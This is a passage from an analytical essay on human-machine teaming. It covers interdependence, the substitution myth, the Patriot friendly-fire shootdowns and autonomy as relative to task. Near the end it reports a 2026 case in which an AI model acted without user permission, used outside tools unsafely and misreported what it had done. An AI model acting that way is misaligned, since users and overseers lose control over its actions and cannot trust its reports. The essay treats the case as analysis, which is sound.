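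The reply also changes the Basic Compact. *Ten Challenges* requires an agent to "understand" and "accept" the joint goals of the enterprise. An engineer can program a machine to report that it is failing, and its partners may need nothing more, but nobody can hold the machine to a promise. The manufacturer and the airline must then commit to telling the pilot about a failure, and the compact becomes a specification they have to meet.

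It also narrows the dispute about tools. A good tool is predictable and easy to steer, so Shneiderman could accept the top row of the table without calling anything a teammate. The idea of a team is more useful where a machine acts between the user's commands. Such a machine has to judge when to interrupt the user and warn her when it is close to its limits, and a designer who thinks only of tools may overlook both problems. When McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, raised the question on a forum for human factors specialists, one respondent chose "teammate", defined by interdependence, different roles and a common goal, and suggested treating machines as members of another species. Bruni et al., who build such systems, call the debate "quite sterile" and propose the word "sidekick". None of these arguments settles which word leads to better machines, which is an empirical question.

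Two people who misunderstand each other can share the work of finding and correcting the problem. A person working with a machine that cannot detect misunderstandings has to do all of that work. According to Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because people are resourceful enough to cope with uncommunicative machines. If that is right, records of successful operation can hide a large amount of coordination work done by the operators.

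## What interdependence means

Operators can make up for an uncommunicative machine without anyone writing down what they do. A designer who wants the machine to take over some of that work has to list it, starting with what the person and the machine need from each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers definitions for this purpose. It presents a method for designing robots that work closely with people, whose central idea is interdependence. Researchers in sociology, psychology and computing had used that term for decades, often without defining it and sometimes as a synonym for dependence.

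### From capacity to interdependence

Johnson and his co-authors begin with capacity, which they define as all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources an entity must itself have to do an activity competently alone. Their example is a robot that fetches a can of soda. It needs the skills to plan a route, avoid obstacles, open the refrigerator and pick up the can. It has to know where the refrigerator is and how to identify the right can. It also needs enough battery charge and, if somebody wants the drink within 30 seconds, enough speed.

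An entity is dependent if it lacks a capacity that the activity requires in a given context, and independent if it lacks none. Neither definition involves another party, so a robot that can't open the refrigerator is dependent even in an empty house. Because the definitions depend on context, the same robot may be independent when it has five minutes for the task but dependent when it has half a minute.

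Johnson and colleagues define interdependence, by contrast, as the "complementary relationships that two or more parties rely on" to manage dependencies in joint activity. If a robot can't open a refrigerator and a person opens it for the robot, the robot's inability is the dependence, and the arrangement for the person to open it is the interdependence. A full description includes both the reason for the relationship and the remedy.

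Johnson and his co-authors reject the common dictionary definition of interdependence, "mutual dependence", as too simple for the relationships they had observed between people and machines. Their own definitions show two problems with it. Two parties can work better together even when neither lacks anything and so neither is dependent. "Mutual dependence" also covers only the reason for a relationship and leaves out the remedy, which is the part a designer can build.

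### Permissions, and needs that a remedy creates

A relationship may also exist because of regulation, meaning anything outside a party that constrains or steers its behaviour, such as permissions, lines of authority, delegated tasks and agreed sequences. A delivery robot may be able to enter an operating theatre but still need a nurse's permission. Better sensors or a stronger arm can supply a missing capacity, but no improvement to the robot removes the need for permission, because the hospital decides that.

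Meeting one need can create another. In the paper's example, a blind person relies on a guide dog to navigate, so she also has to control where the dog takes her for as long as she needs it. Johnson and colleagues trace the need for navigation to a missing capacity, and the need for control to obligations that come with the relationship. Meeting the second need may create further needs. Similarly, a driver who hands the steering to a lane-keeping system needs to know whether the system is still steering.

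The distinction between missing capacities and regulation is not always sharp, since one could also say that the dog lacks the knowledge of where its owner wants to go. It is more useful for a designer to ask when the need arose. Blindness is part of the original problem, whereas the need to direct the dog comes from the solution and is one of its drawbacks.

### Hard and soft relationships

Johnson and colleagues call a relationship hard if the parties can't carry out the joint activity without it. Two people moving a wardrobe that neither can lift alone have a hard relationship. In a soft relationship, the activity could go ahead without help but may go better with it. Someone who can carry a box downstairs alone may still be glad when a friend tells him there is one more step. The paper's examples of soft relationships include telling a teammate that you are running late, offering to pick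 up a prescription and mentioning that it has started to rain.

Machines can have soft relationships too. In a system the roboticist Terrence Fong described in 2001, a vehicle that was unsure about an obstacle showed its operator a picture and a yes-or-no question about whether it could drive through. If the operator didn't answer in time, the vehicle decided for itself.

The definition also requires relationships to be complementary, which the paper illustrates with a train. A cargo car depends on the engine to move, and the engine depends on the car because it has no room for cargo of its own. The coupling has to fit both, and both have to bear the load. Johnson and colleagues add that this is true only because the two are jointly moving cargo, since otherwise the engine could leave without the car.

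Suppose the engine is returning an empty car to the depot. The car still needs the engine, but it contributes nothing except being the thing that has to be moved. If that counts as a contribution, a wardrobe is a partner of the two people carrying it. The requirement that each party contribute therefore excludes something only if contributing means bringing a capacity to the activity, and in that case the empty car doesn't meet it.

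An earlier article by the same group, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), fits this reading because it treats a small amount of independence as a prerequisite for interdependence. Its example is the history of drones. Engineers first made drones fly stably and follow a route, then asked how much to let them do unsupervised. Johnson and colleagues expected the next question to be how several drones could work as a team with their operators.

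### Thompson's types and coordination theory

The sociologist James Thompson had already divided interdependence into three types in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*, according to how the output of one unit in an organisation affects another:

- **Pooled.** The units contribute separately to the whole, as two branches of a restaurant chain contribute to its profits.
- **Sequential.** One unit's output is the next one's input, as when a central bakery supplies a branch.
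- **Reciprocal.** Outputs go both ways, as between a kitchen that sends out plates and a dining room that sends back orders and complaints.

Common rules can coordinate pooled units, and a schedule can coordinate a sequence. Reciprocal units have to keep adjusting to each other, which takes more effort. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the resulting predictions. Organisations trying to limit this effort will first place reciprocally interdependent jobs together, then sequentially interdependent ones, and will group the remaining jobs by similarity so that standard rules can cover them.

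In *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), Malone and Crowston looked at activities instead of units. They defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities, and they matched common dependencies with ways of managing them. If three workers need the same machine, for example, they can take turns, book time slots, let a manager decide, or bid for it. If one activity produces something that another uses, the first has to finish in time, and somebody has to move the product to where it is needed and make sure it is usable.

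Coordination theory, as this approach became known, places dependencies between tasks so that an analyst can see what happens when a different person takes over a task. Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in *Coordination Theory*, apply it to a restaurant, where the waiter manages the link between cooking and eating. The waiter takes the order so that the food suits the customer, then carries the plate to the table. As with the guide dog, this remedy creates a new dependency, because the waiter has to know when the food is ready. Restaurants have used shouts, bells, numbered lights and pagers to signal this.

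Suppose the restaurant buys a robot that carries plates to the tables but has no arms to unload them. The three accounts classify parts of the work differently:

| Part of the work | Thompson's types | Coordination theory | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot may leave only after the cook loads the plate and presses a button | Sequential | One activity has to finish before another starts | Regulatory relationship |
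| A waiter lifts the plate off the robot | Sequential | Transfer from one activity to another | Hard relationship, because the robot lacks a capacity |
| Two cooks need the same grill | Pooled | Shared resource | Unclear, because each cook could do the job alone |
| A waiter pulls a chair out of the robot's path, although the robot could steer round it | None | None, unless moving the chair counts as an activity | Soft relationship |

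Thompson's types help a manager decide who should work near whom. But they put the button and the missing arms in the same class, although a robot with arms would need only the button. Crowston and colleagues recognise that some tasks require particular skills, which would cover the missing arms. But they describe dependencies as constraints on how people can perform tasks, and the chair imposes no constraint. An analyst could still list "moving the chair" as an activity, since Malone and Crowston accept that there is no single right way to divide up a situation.

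Coordination theory handles the grill example best because it includes a list of ways to share one. The 2014 definitions fit this example poorly. They treat dependence as something one party lacks, and neither cook lacks anything until the other starts cooking. A busy grill could count as a missing resource in that context, but then the dependence comes from the other cook, and the definition leaves out other parties. The coactive account is more useful for the arms and the chair because it separates needs that a better robot would remove from help that is merely welcome.

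### When a helpful act counts

The chair example also shows that a soft relationship requires very little. The examples in the 2014 paper are almost as minor, and any act that makes joint work go a little better seems to qualify. A concept this broad gives a designer no basis for choosing which kinds of help to support.

This breadth also weakens one of the group's main claims, that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft interdependence. If soft interdependence is whatever improves performance, great teams manage it well more or less by definition. Johnson and colleagues base the claim on their own observations and give no measurements.

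The definition covers only joint activity in which the parties rely on the relationship, so a stranger who happens to hold a door open doesn't count. For each part of a task, an analyst using the method judges whether another party could supply something essential, make the work more reliable, make it more efficient or do nothing useful, in which case there is no interdependence. In a simulated robot competition with a network delay of at least half a second, Johnson's team decided that the operator could contribute little to keeping the robot balanced as it walked.

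But help is hard to treat as optional once people rely on it. A driver who relies on a passenger to look out for the motorway exit may stop looking for it herself, and then she needs the passenger. Soft relationships can become hard, so an analyst's classification may be right when a system is new and wrong a year later.

An analyst could test whether a relationship matters by fixing the activity, the conditions and the standard of success in advance, and then removing the relationship. If the work no longer meets the standard, the relationship was hard. If the work still meets it but takes longer or goes wrong more often, the relationship was soft. If nothing changes, there was no interdependence.

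The standard has to be set first because the 2014 method treats help that improves reliability as optional. Under that method, a person who checks a robot that recognises coffee mugs nine times in ten has a soft relationship with it. So does a nurse who checks a robot that picks the right medicine nine times in ten, even though a hospital would consider her check essential.

The test also has to include coordination costs. The 2014 paper does not directly address how to control these costs, and Malone and Crowston warn that more coordination is not always worthwhile. Suppose Fong's vehicle judges 90 of 100 obstacles correctly alone and 98 with the operator's help, and each question takes ten seconds of the operator's time. Asking about all 100 obstacles takes about 17 minutes and prevents eight mistakes. The questions save about an hour if each mistake takes ten minutes to fix, but they waste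 time if each takes only one minute.

In their 2011 article, Johnson and colleagues made the bolder claim that interdependence offers "a great deal of predictive power". They argued that it can show a designer what is critical, what is optional and how a change in capabilities will affect relationships. Their example is a computer that selects an action only when a person asks it to. If a designer lets it select without being asked, they reason, the person loses a way of directing it and no longer sees the options. This plausibly describes the new design but does not show whether people will perform worse with it. To test the claim properly, analysts would rank several designs before anyone builds them, then compare the ranking with how well people perform with each. The test would be most informative for designs at the same level of automation, because a scale of levels cannot rank those.

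Researchers seem to skip this step easily, judging by how they have used coordination theory. Crowston and colleagues classified 232 publications that cited the theory and found that about half only mentioned it, while a fifth made some use of its list of dependencies and mechanisms. They concede that the theory's form makes it hard to test and suggest that testable hypotheses would probably name factors that are necessary but not sufficient for better coordination. A claim of hard interdependence is already a hypothesis of this kind, and a single team that does the job to the agreed standard without the relationship would refute it. A claim of soft interdependence is harder to refute, because it takes many comparable runs to show that the help made no difference.

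## Whether a machine can simply replace a person at a task

The substitution assumption is that when a machine takes over one person's job, in a control room for example, it simply fills that person's place and the ways people there depend on one another otherwise stay the same. Bradshaw and colleagues reject this belief as their sixth myth, along with a more ambitious version in which the machine multiplies what each person can do. The phrase "substitution myth" comes from a 1997 handbook chapter, *Automation Surprises*, by Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings.

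Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, considers it a myth that a machine can simply replace a person at a task, because a machine with a larger role changes what people do and how they cooperate. He also thinks the myth is unproductive, because it commits developers to slow trial and error and keeps them from inventing new uses for computers.

The assumption combines three claims:

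- Work divides into functions that a designer can list and assign one at a time.
- A function stays the same when it passes from a person to a machine.
- The transfer leaves the functions that people keep as they were.

### Dividing the work

Nehemiah Jordan attacked the first of these claims in 1963. De Winter and Dodou report that he accepted the facts in every version of the Fitts list but rejected comparing people with machines, which he thought would end by removing the person. He wrote that people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible, so each supplies what the other lacks. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces this comparison through the whole discipline, which from the start used training, design and automation to make people perform as reliably as the machines it compared them with.

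Peter Hancock and Stephen Scallen argued in 1996 that dividing tasks between people and machines is also difficult in practice, because designers never know enough about future situations to describe and assign every task. Many functions are shared between the two. To keep an aircraft level, for example, the pilot sets the altitude, the autopilot holds it and the pilot checks the result.

Designers often automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people, without checking that the remaining tasks make a sensible job. Kitchen Soap (2013), an engineering blog, calls this the left-over principle and quotes Alphonse Chapanis, who co-wrote the 1951 Fitts report and thought it reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized".

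*MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (Dekker and Woods, 2002) concludes that methods based on substituting machines for people cannot make progress on coordination. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) The human factors researcher Gavan Lintern replied that nobody who wants to work with engineers can take seriously the idea of abandoning function allocation. He has a point, since somebody must decide what a program will do before anyone can write it, even if the goal is to make the program a good team player.

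Later work has mostly kept function allocation and widened it. *Function allocation in complex systems* treats it as part of designing the whole organisation, and *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites Dekker and Woods for the requirement that it cover cooperation as well as who does what. Dividing work into functions is therefore defensible as a modelling step, but it does harm when the designer assumes the list of functions is complete.

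### What changes when a machine does the job

Dekker and Woods have a better case against the claim that a function stays the same when a machine takes it over. They argue that automation transforms how people work and makes them adapt their skills and routines, and a count of who does what doesn't measure these qualitative effects. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of writing an essay on a computer instead of with a pencil. The computer is faster in some respects, but it is useless in a power cut and requires different skills. A household robot likewise gives its owner the new job of setting its goals and checking its progress.

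A person who does a task also learns from doing it. A pilot who levels the aircraft by hand knows that it is levelling off. An autopilot can level the aircraft just as well, but the pilot then has to get that knowledge some other way. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews who had misunderstood their automation generally discovered this when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there might be little time to recover.

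De Winter and Dodou think critics have treated Fitts unfairly here. Woods describes the Fitts list as resting on the idea that people and machines are, or can be, equivalent. De Winter and Dodou call this false, because abilities that only people had are a central theme of the list. They are right that Fitts did not consider people and machines interchangeable in general. But the list implies that they are interchangeable for the functions it assigns to machines, which are the functions at issue. Routine altitude-keeping, for example, is clearly a machine's task under the list.

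### What happens to the rest of the work

The claim that people's remaining work stays the same is the easiest to refute, because somebody now has to supervise the machine. *Detecting Occurrences of the "Substitution Myth"* gives engineers a template for including this supervision in their system models, since current modelling practice lets them leave it out. Supervisors need to be able to see and redirect what the machine does, and in *How to make automated systems team players* Christoffersen and Woods ask designers to make both possible from the beginning.

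The remaining work can also become harder because people get less practice. Fitts and his co-authors warned in 1951 that a pilot who routinely used automatic landing equipment might lose the skill of landing by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued more generally that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them.

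Sarter, Woods and Billings compared eight promises made for automation with what researchers had observed. The table below paraphrases the version Bradshaw and colleagues printed in 2013.

| The promise | What researchers observed |
|---|---|
| A machine does a person's work and performance improves | People's roles change, and so do familiar habits |
| The machine takes work off people | It creates new mental work, often at the wrong moment |
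| It focuses attention on the right answer | People have more to keep track of and find it harder to stay aware of everything |
| People need less knowledge | They need new knowledge, and may lack the context to make decisions |
| The machine works on its own | It succeeds only through teamwork with people and other machines |
| People need the same feedback as before | New roles require new kinds of feedback |
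| The system becomes more flexible | Extra features and modes bring new errors and new routes to failure |
| People make fewer errors | People and machines both fail, and poor coordination causes new problems |

Much of the evidence comes from airline cockpits. Woods and Sarter combined simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and their trainers. They describe an "escalation principle", which holds that people have to process more information when there is more trouble or events move faster. Any effort needed to operate a computer tends to fall at the same busy moments. The flight computer saves the crew work in cruise, when they have little to do, but they have to type into it during the descent when a controller changes the runway. Earl Wiener, who studied cockpit automation in the 1980s, called such designs clumsy automation.

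Training managers told Woods and Sarter that manufacturers were building systems that took more time to learn than was available for training. Some airlines taught a set of basic modes and left pilots to learn the others while flying passengers. One manager said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off.

Woods and Sarter found that surprises were most likely when the machine acted without having just been instructed to, the crew did not fully understand how it worked, and the displays gave weak signals about what it would do next. The table's row on feedback is therefore more useful than most of the others, because a designer can change at least the signals.

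Bradshaw and colleagues describe the right-hand column as "empirical results", but it contains no rates and doesn't disprove the claims in the left-hand column. A crew might make fewer errors overall while making some new ones. Woods and Sarter credit cockpit technology with economic and safety benefits, and they report that most coordination breakdowns had no significant consequences because pilots' expertise usually made up for them. The studies establish that automation changed the crew's work and that these changes led to some accidents, but not that airlines would have been safer without it.

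### Where the saved effort goes

Even when a machine saves effort, the operator may not get the benefit. Woods quotes Anthony Cordesman and Abraham Wagner's review of equipment used in the 1991 Gulf War. Engineers had designed much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but commanders used nearly every improvement to ask for more work, done faster and in more complicated ways. Woods took the military terms out of the passage and remarked that it could have come from studies of health care or air traffic management.

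Woods generalises this as the law of stretched systems. Every system operates at its capacity, and as soon as something improves, people use the improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". He credits the idea to earlier writers, including Rasmussen and Larry Hirschhorn.

If an air traffic controller looks after 10 aircraft and each needs four minutes of attention an hour, she is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. A new decision aid that halves the time per aircraft would reduce this to 20 minutes if nothing else changed. But her managers notice the spare time and give her 20 aircraft, so she is busy for 40 minutes again. If the aid then fails, the 20 aircraft need 80 minutes of attention an hour, which she cannot give, although she could handle all her traffic without the aid before it was introduced.

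The improvement in this example is real, since one controller now handles twice as much traffic. The law concerns who receives the gain, and it explains why the margin for coping with failure may shrink even though the machine works. Woods and Sarter saw the same pressure in pilot training. When training methods improved, airlines tended to train pilots to the same standard in less time rather than to a higher standard.

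"Every system" is too strong, though, because the law holds only where more work is waiting and somebody has an incentive to take it on. A householder who buys a washing machine may wash clothes more often, but people want only so many clean clothes. The law also doesn't imply that employers will keep the same number of people. They can use the gain to cut staff and keep everyone who remains as busy as before.

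According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the US Navy founded its Human Systems Integration programme partly on the belief that more capable machines would let it sail large ships with fewer people. They object that the programme's developers paid too little attention to how people and machines in mixed teams depend on one another. Their example shows that planners held the substitution assumption, but they give no figures for how the ships fared, so it does not show how the assumption affected them.

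A machine that can do one of a person's tasks cannot necessarily replace the person, who may have other work. On a ship, for example, a sailor who stands watch also repairs equipment, cleans and fights fires. Suppose that automation removes an eight-hour watch from each of ten sailors, who also spend four hours a day on maintenance. If planners count only the watches and send all ten sailors ashore, the Navy saves 80 hours of watchkeeping a day but loses 40 hours of maintenance. The equipment still needs that maintenance, and the new machines add to it.

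### The Patriot shootdowns

The critics' most serious example is the Patriot, the US Army's highly automated air defence system, which fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts that Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq after the system wrongly identified them as enemy missiles. Kevin Main and David Williams died in a British Tornado, and Nathan White died in a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. In a third incident, on 25 March, a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) lists no injuries in that case.

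In the summer and autumn of 2004, an Army Research Laboratory team that included the engineering psychologist John Hawley reviewed the shootdowns. The team read documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train and operate it. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, gives the team's two main findings. The first was "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers had automated functions, and the Army had put them into use, without due regard for the effects on human performance. The operators' role became a by-product of the automation. The second was that crews misused the automation.

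The crews were left to supervise a system that was mostly right and to supply the judgment it lacked when it was wrong. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. He places the Patriot in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and automation reliable enough to leave alone. A person still had formal authority over the missiles but could do little with it in practice.

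*Myths of Automation, Part 2* (Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw, 2014) uses the Patriot friendly fire case to illustrate the myths. The case only partly illustrates the substitution assumption, because a simpler explanation is that the machine did its own job badly. Government Executive obtained an Army briefing that described electronic identification of aircraft as having shown "low reliability" (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Hawley later wrote in *Controlling armed robots* that the core issue was the system's inability to handle unusual or ambiguous cases, which inadequate training made worse.

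These explanations fit together. A machine that fails on unusual cases needs an expert working with it, but people who believe the machine has replaced the expert see no reason to train one. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) lists the idea that automated equipment needs less training among the false beliefs common in military buying. But armies also undertrain crews for ordinary reasons such as lack of money and time, so the Patriot case can't show that this belief caused the undertraining.

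Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, gives the friendly-fire rate as 18% of engagements, or two of 11 launches. With so few launches, the result is statistically compatible with an underlying rate of anything from about 2% to about 52%. The shooting down of two friendly aircraft was reason enough for an inquiry, but the 18% figure is a poor measure of how often the system would fail.

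The case also does not show that people would have done better without the machine. A Defense Science Board task force that studied the Patriot called its missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success" despite the shootdowns, SpaceNews reported. It is more useful to compare the Patriot with similar equipment that is run differently. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a comparable system for ships, and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. The Army has slowly moved away from using the Patriot in its fully automatic mode, according to Hawley.

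### Where machines did replace people

Some machines have taken over nearly all of a task that people used to do. Lift attendants once started and stopped the car with a lever, lined it up with each floor and opened the doors. Telephone operators asked callers for a number and connected them by plugging in a cord. Automatic lifts and exchanges ended most of this work, and nobody now supervises a lift from one floor to the next. Bradshaw and colleagues concede that minimising human involvement is sometimes a defensible goal, and give some factory jobs as examples.

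Machines did not take over even these jobs completely. Passengers press the button and callers enter the number themselves. Mechanics maintain the lifts, and somebody has to answer when a passenger is trapped. An attendant might also have directed visitors or noticed a stranger, and building owners either gave that work to a receptionist or left it undone.

Several conditions kept the remainder small. The machine had to handle few situations, and engineers could specify them. They could also change the surroundings to suit the machine, for example by fitting doors that stop the car from moving while they are open. When a lift fails, it can stop and wait, which an aircraft cannot do. The mechanic who repairs it doesn't need to know what the lift was doing a minute earlier. This fits de Winter and Dodou's defence of the Fitts list, since the work that passed to the machines was routine.

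Cases like these are underrepresented in the critics' evidence because cognitive systems engineers study people at work with machines. Where a machine has replaced people completely, there is no operator to interview or crew to put in a simulator. The studies therefore come mostly from cockpits, hospitals and the armed forces, where people have stayed because the work is hard to automate.

A rough calculation shows when the remainder matters. The time saved on each case is the time a person used to spend on it, minus the time spent supervising the machine, minus the chance that the machine needs rescuing multiplied by the time a rescue takes:

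saving = *t* − *m* − *p* × *r*

Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to check an insurance form, and the office brings in a program to do the checking. If the clerk spends one minute reviewing each result, and 5% of forms take 40 minutes to sort out, the office saves an average of 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 minutes a form. If the clerks get out of practice and those forms take 90 minutes each, the office loses an average of half a minute a form (5 − 1 − 4.5 = −0.5). An automatic lift needs almost no supervision and its passengers rarely need rescuing, so it saves almost all of the attendant's time.

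No form in that office is urgent, and the clerk can leave a difficult one until the afternoon. Frequent exceptions and fading skill can therefore be enough to make the substitution assumption fail even where tasks are loosely coupled, meaning that a problem in one does not immediately disturb the others. Tight coupling makes matters worse because a person has to fix the problem at a particular moment, which the calculation doesn't take into account. A Patriot crew that needs ten minutes to work out what the system has done will reach the right answer too late to act on it.

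The assumption that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else is false, even for lifts. It can still be a very good approximation if exceptions are rare, failures can wait to be fixed, and nobody else relied on what the displaced person knew. Dekker and Woods argue persuasively that a designer should never take these conditions for granted. Their stronger claim, that allocating functions cannot help with coordination at all, does not follow, because checking the conditions requires the designer to ask what the person used to do.

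## Autonomy as relative to task and situation

One could fairly call an automatic lift autonomous because it works well without an attendant, but it goes only where passengers send it and could not carry them across the street. People also use the word for drones, spacecraft and computer programs that write other programs, and Bradshaw and colleagues think it misleads them about all of these. Three of their seven myths are about the word itself: that autonomy is a single quantity (the first), that engineers can install it as a component (the third), and that the systems people call autonomous really are autonomous (the fourth). Bradshaw and colleagues give much the same answer to all three, which is that a machine's autonomy depends on what it is doing, where it is doing it, and who could help or stop it.

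### Two meanings of one word

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law. Bradshaw and colleagues find two senses of it in everyday use. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. For a machine, self-sufficiency is what it can do without help, and self-directedness is what people let it do. Neither implies the other. For example, a region may govern itself and still need money from the capital.

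A machine can be fully self-sufficient without being self-directed. Johnson and colleagues in 2011 described a computer that finds the options, selects an action when a person asks it to, carries out the action and reports the result. It is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency because it does every step itself, but it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness because it does nothing on its own initiative. It is at level 6 on the ten-level scale, and an engineer might call it semi-autonomous, which is wrong in both senses.

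Other researchers have defined autonomy differently. In a 2002 book on software agents, Sviatoslav Brainov and Henry Hexmoor measured it by an agent's independence from its physical environment or social group, while Michael Luck and his co-authors defined it as the ability to generate one's own goals, which an agent either has or lacks. Bradshaw and colleagues classify the second definition as a version of self-sufficiency, although choosing one's own goals seems closer to self-directedness. This classification doesn't affect their argument against treating autonomy as a single quantity, since they claim only that it has at least two dimensions.

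### When ability and permission part

Bradshaw and colleagues cross the two dimensions in a figure, with self-sufficiency along the bottom and self-directedness up the side. Each corner has a typical problem:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: people let the machine act freely in a situation it can't handle | Poor understanding: the machine is able and free, but people can't follow what it is doing |
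| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do or control nearly everything | Under-reliance: people prevent the machine from using abilities it has |

Designers usually want to relieve the burden on operators, so they improve a machine until people can trust it to work alone. In the figure, the recommended path runs diagonally from the bottom left to the top right, raising ability and freedom together. But a machine in the top right corner may have exactly as much freedom as its ability justifies and still leave its operators unsure what it is doing, a problem Woods calls "strong silent automation". Designers therefore also need to consider observability, which the figure doesn't measure.

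The early Mars rovers belong in the bottom right corner. They could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A mistake might have had serious consequences, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues describe under-reliance as an error, but this kind of caution may be correct. Suppose that a rover saves one day whenever it plans a drive itself, that each such drive has a 1% chance of wrecking it, and that the engineers' own plans carry no risk. With 200 days of the mission left, the expected loss from letting the rover plan a drive is two days, which outweighs the day saved. With 50 days left, the expected loss is half a day, so NASA should let the rover plan. The rover's ability is the same in both cases, but the right amount of freedom depends on how much NASA stands to lose.

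The rover's position in the figure also changes with the task. It might be good at steering around a rock but hopeless at deciding which rock a geologist would want to see. Two dimensions are better than one, but they can describe a machine only in relation to a particular task.

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story carried by CNA. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* gives the reasons. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It also did not always tell users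 truthfully what it had and hadn't done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", Jain's term for giving up when the model meets an obstacle. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope or on how it reported its work to the user. The evidence is OpenAI's own description of its internal tests, so outsiders can't judge how large the problem was. By late November the company had released newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*.

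This case doesn't fit neatly into any corner of the figure. Astra was very able to finish tasks, so by that measure withholding it looks like under-reliance, but it fell short on keeping to instructions, and if ability includes that, releasing it would have been over-trust. The case is hard to place because the figure treats freedom as something people grant. NASA could hold a rover back by sending it detailed commands, but a user who tells an AI model to leave a database alone is relying on the model to comply, unless other software blocks its access. Astra sometimes took freedom that nobody had given it, so any description of a machine's autonomy has to list what it may do separately from what it does without asking.

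### A part that engineers can install

The Defense Science Board's task force criticised attempts to define autonomy as "a widget or discrete component". It thought the debate over definitions had wasted time and money and confused the people who build, buy and use military systems. Bradshaw and colleagues took up this criticism in their third myth, that autonomy is a widget. They argue that autonomy is an idealised description of how a machine, its work and its situation interact, so nobody can buy it separately and add it to a machine.

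Suppose a navy fits the same steering software to two identical patrol boats. One crosses open water for a whole day without anybody touching the controls. The other works in a harbour full of ferries and dinghies, where its crew has to take over every few minutes. The same software provides a lot of autonomy in open water and very little in the harbour.

The software is still a component, though, and without it the first boat would need somebody at the wheel. The argument works against a buyer who thinks the purchase settles how much attention the boat will need, but not against an engineer who says the new part made the boat more capable. A part that performed equally well in every boat and every harbour would come close to the widget that Bradshaw and colleagues rule out. General-purpose AI models are the nearest candidates so far, because a company can put the same model into a chatbot,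 a coding tool and a telephone help line.

### What the bare statement leaves out

Bradshaw and colleagues call "autonomous system" a misnomer because no person or machine can perform competently in every task and situation. Even a US Navy SEAL on a mission, who seems about as autonomous as a person can be, depends on his teammates for things one person cannot do alone. His team depends on the wider naval mission and on other military or civilian units working nearby. The Defense Science Board's task force similarly wrote that there are no fully autonomous systems, "just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers".

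Almost any machine is autonomous if the task is small enough. A household thermostat keeps a living room at 20 degrees without help, but it wouldn't work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, because nobody designed it for such cold. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some cars could follow the road but could not deal with traffic, so they were fully autonomous at following an empty road but only semi-autonomous at finishing the course. Even the cars that finished might have been far from autonomous at a related task, such as fetching groceries from a shop.

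Johnson and colleagues conclude that autonomy is "a relationship between the machine and a task in a given situation". The two senses of the word add another term to the relationship, because a machine is always free of somebody's help or somebody's control. Stated exactly, the claim is that "X is autonomous" is incomplete until the speaker names the task, the situation and the source of control. There are two ways to complete it:

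- X *can* do this task in this situation without help from this party.
- X *may* do this task in this situation without control by this party.

A thermostat can hold a living room at 20 degrees without the householder's help, and it may switch the boiler on and off without her approval. It may not lower the setting to 17 degrees, because she controls that. Calling the thermostat autonomous, without further detail, leaves unclear whether we mean what it can do without help or what it may do without permission.

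The examples show that calling a machine autonomous without further detail can mislead, but they don't quite show that it is meaningless. Bradshaw and colleagues contrast competence at everything, which nothing has, with competence at one tiny task, which nearly everything has. Most people who call a machine autonomous mean something in between, and the listener can often tell what from the context. A farmer who hears that a tractor is autonomous will assume that it can plough a field without a driver, not that it can do every job on the farm. The criticism matters most when the speaker and the listener understand the word differently.

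### One number for an AI model

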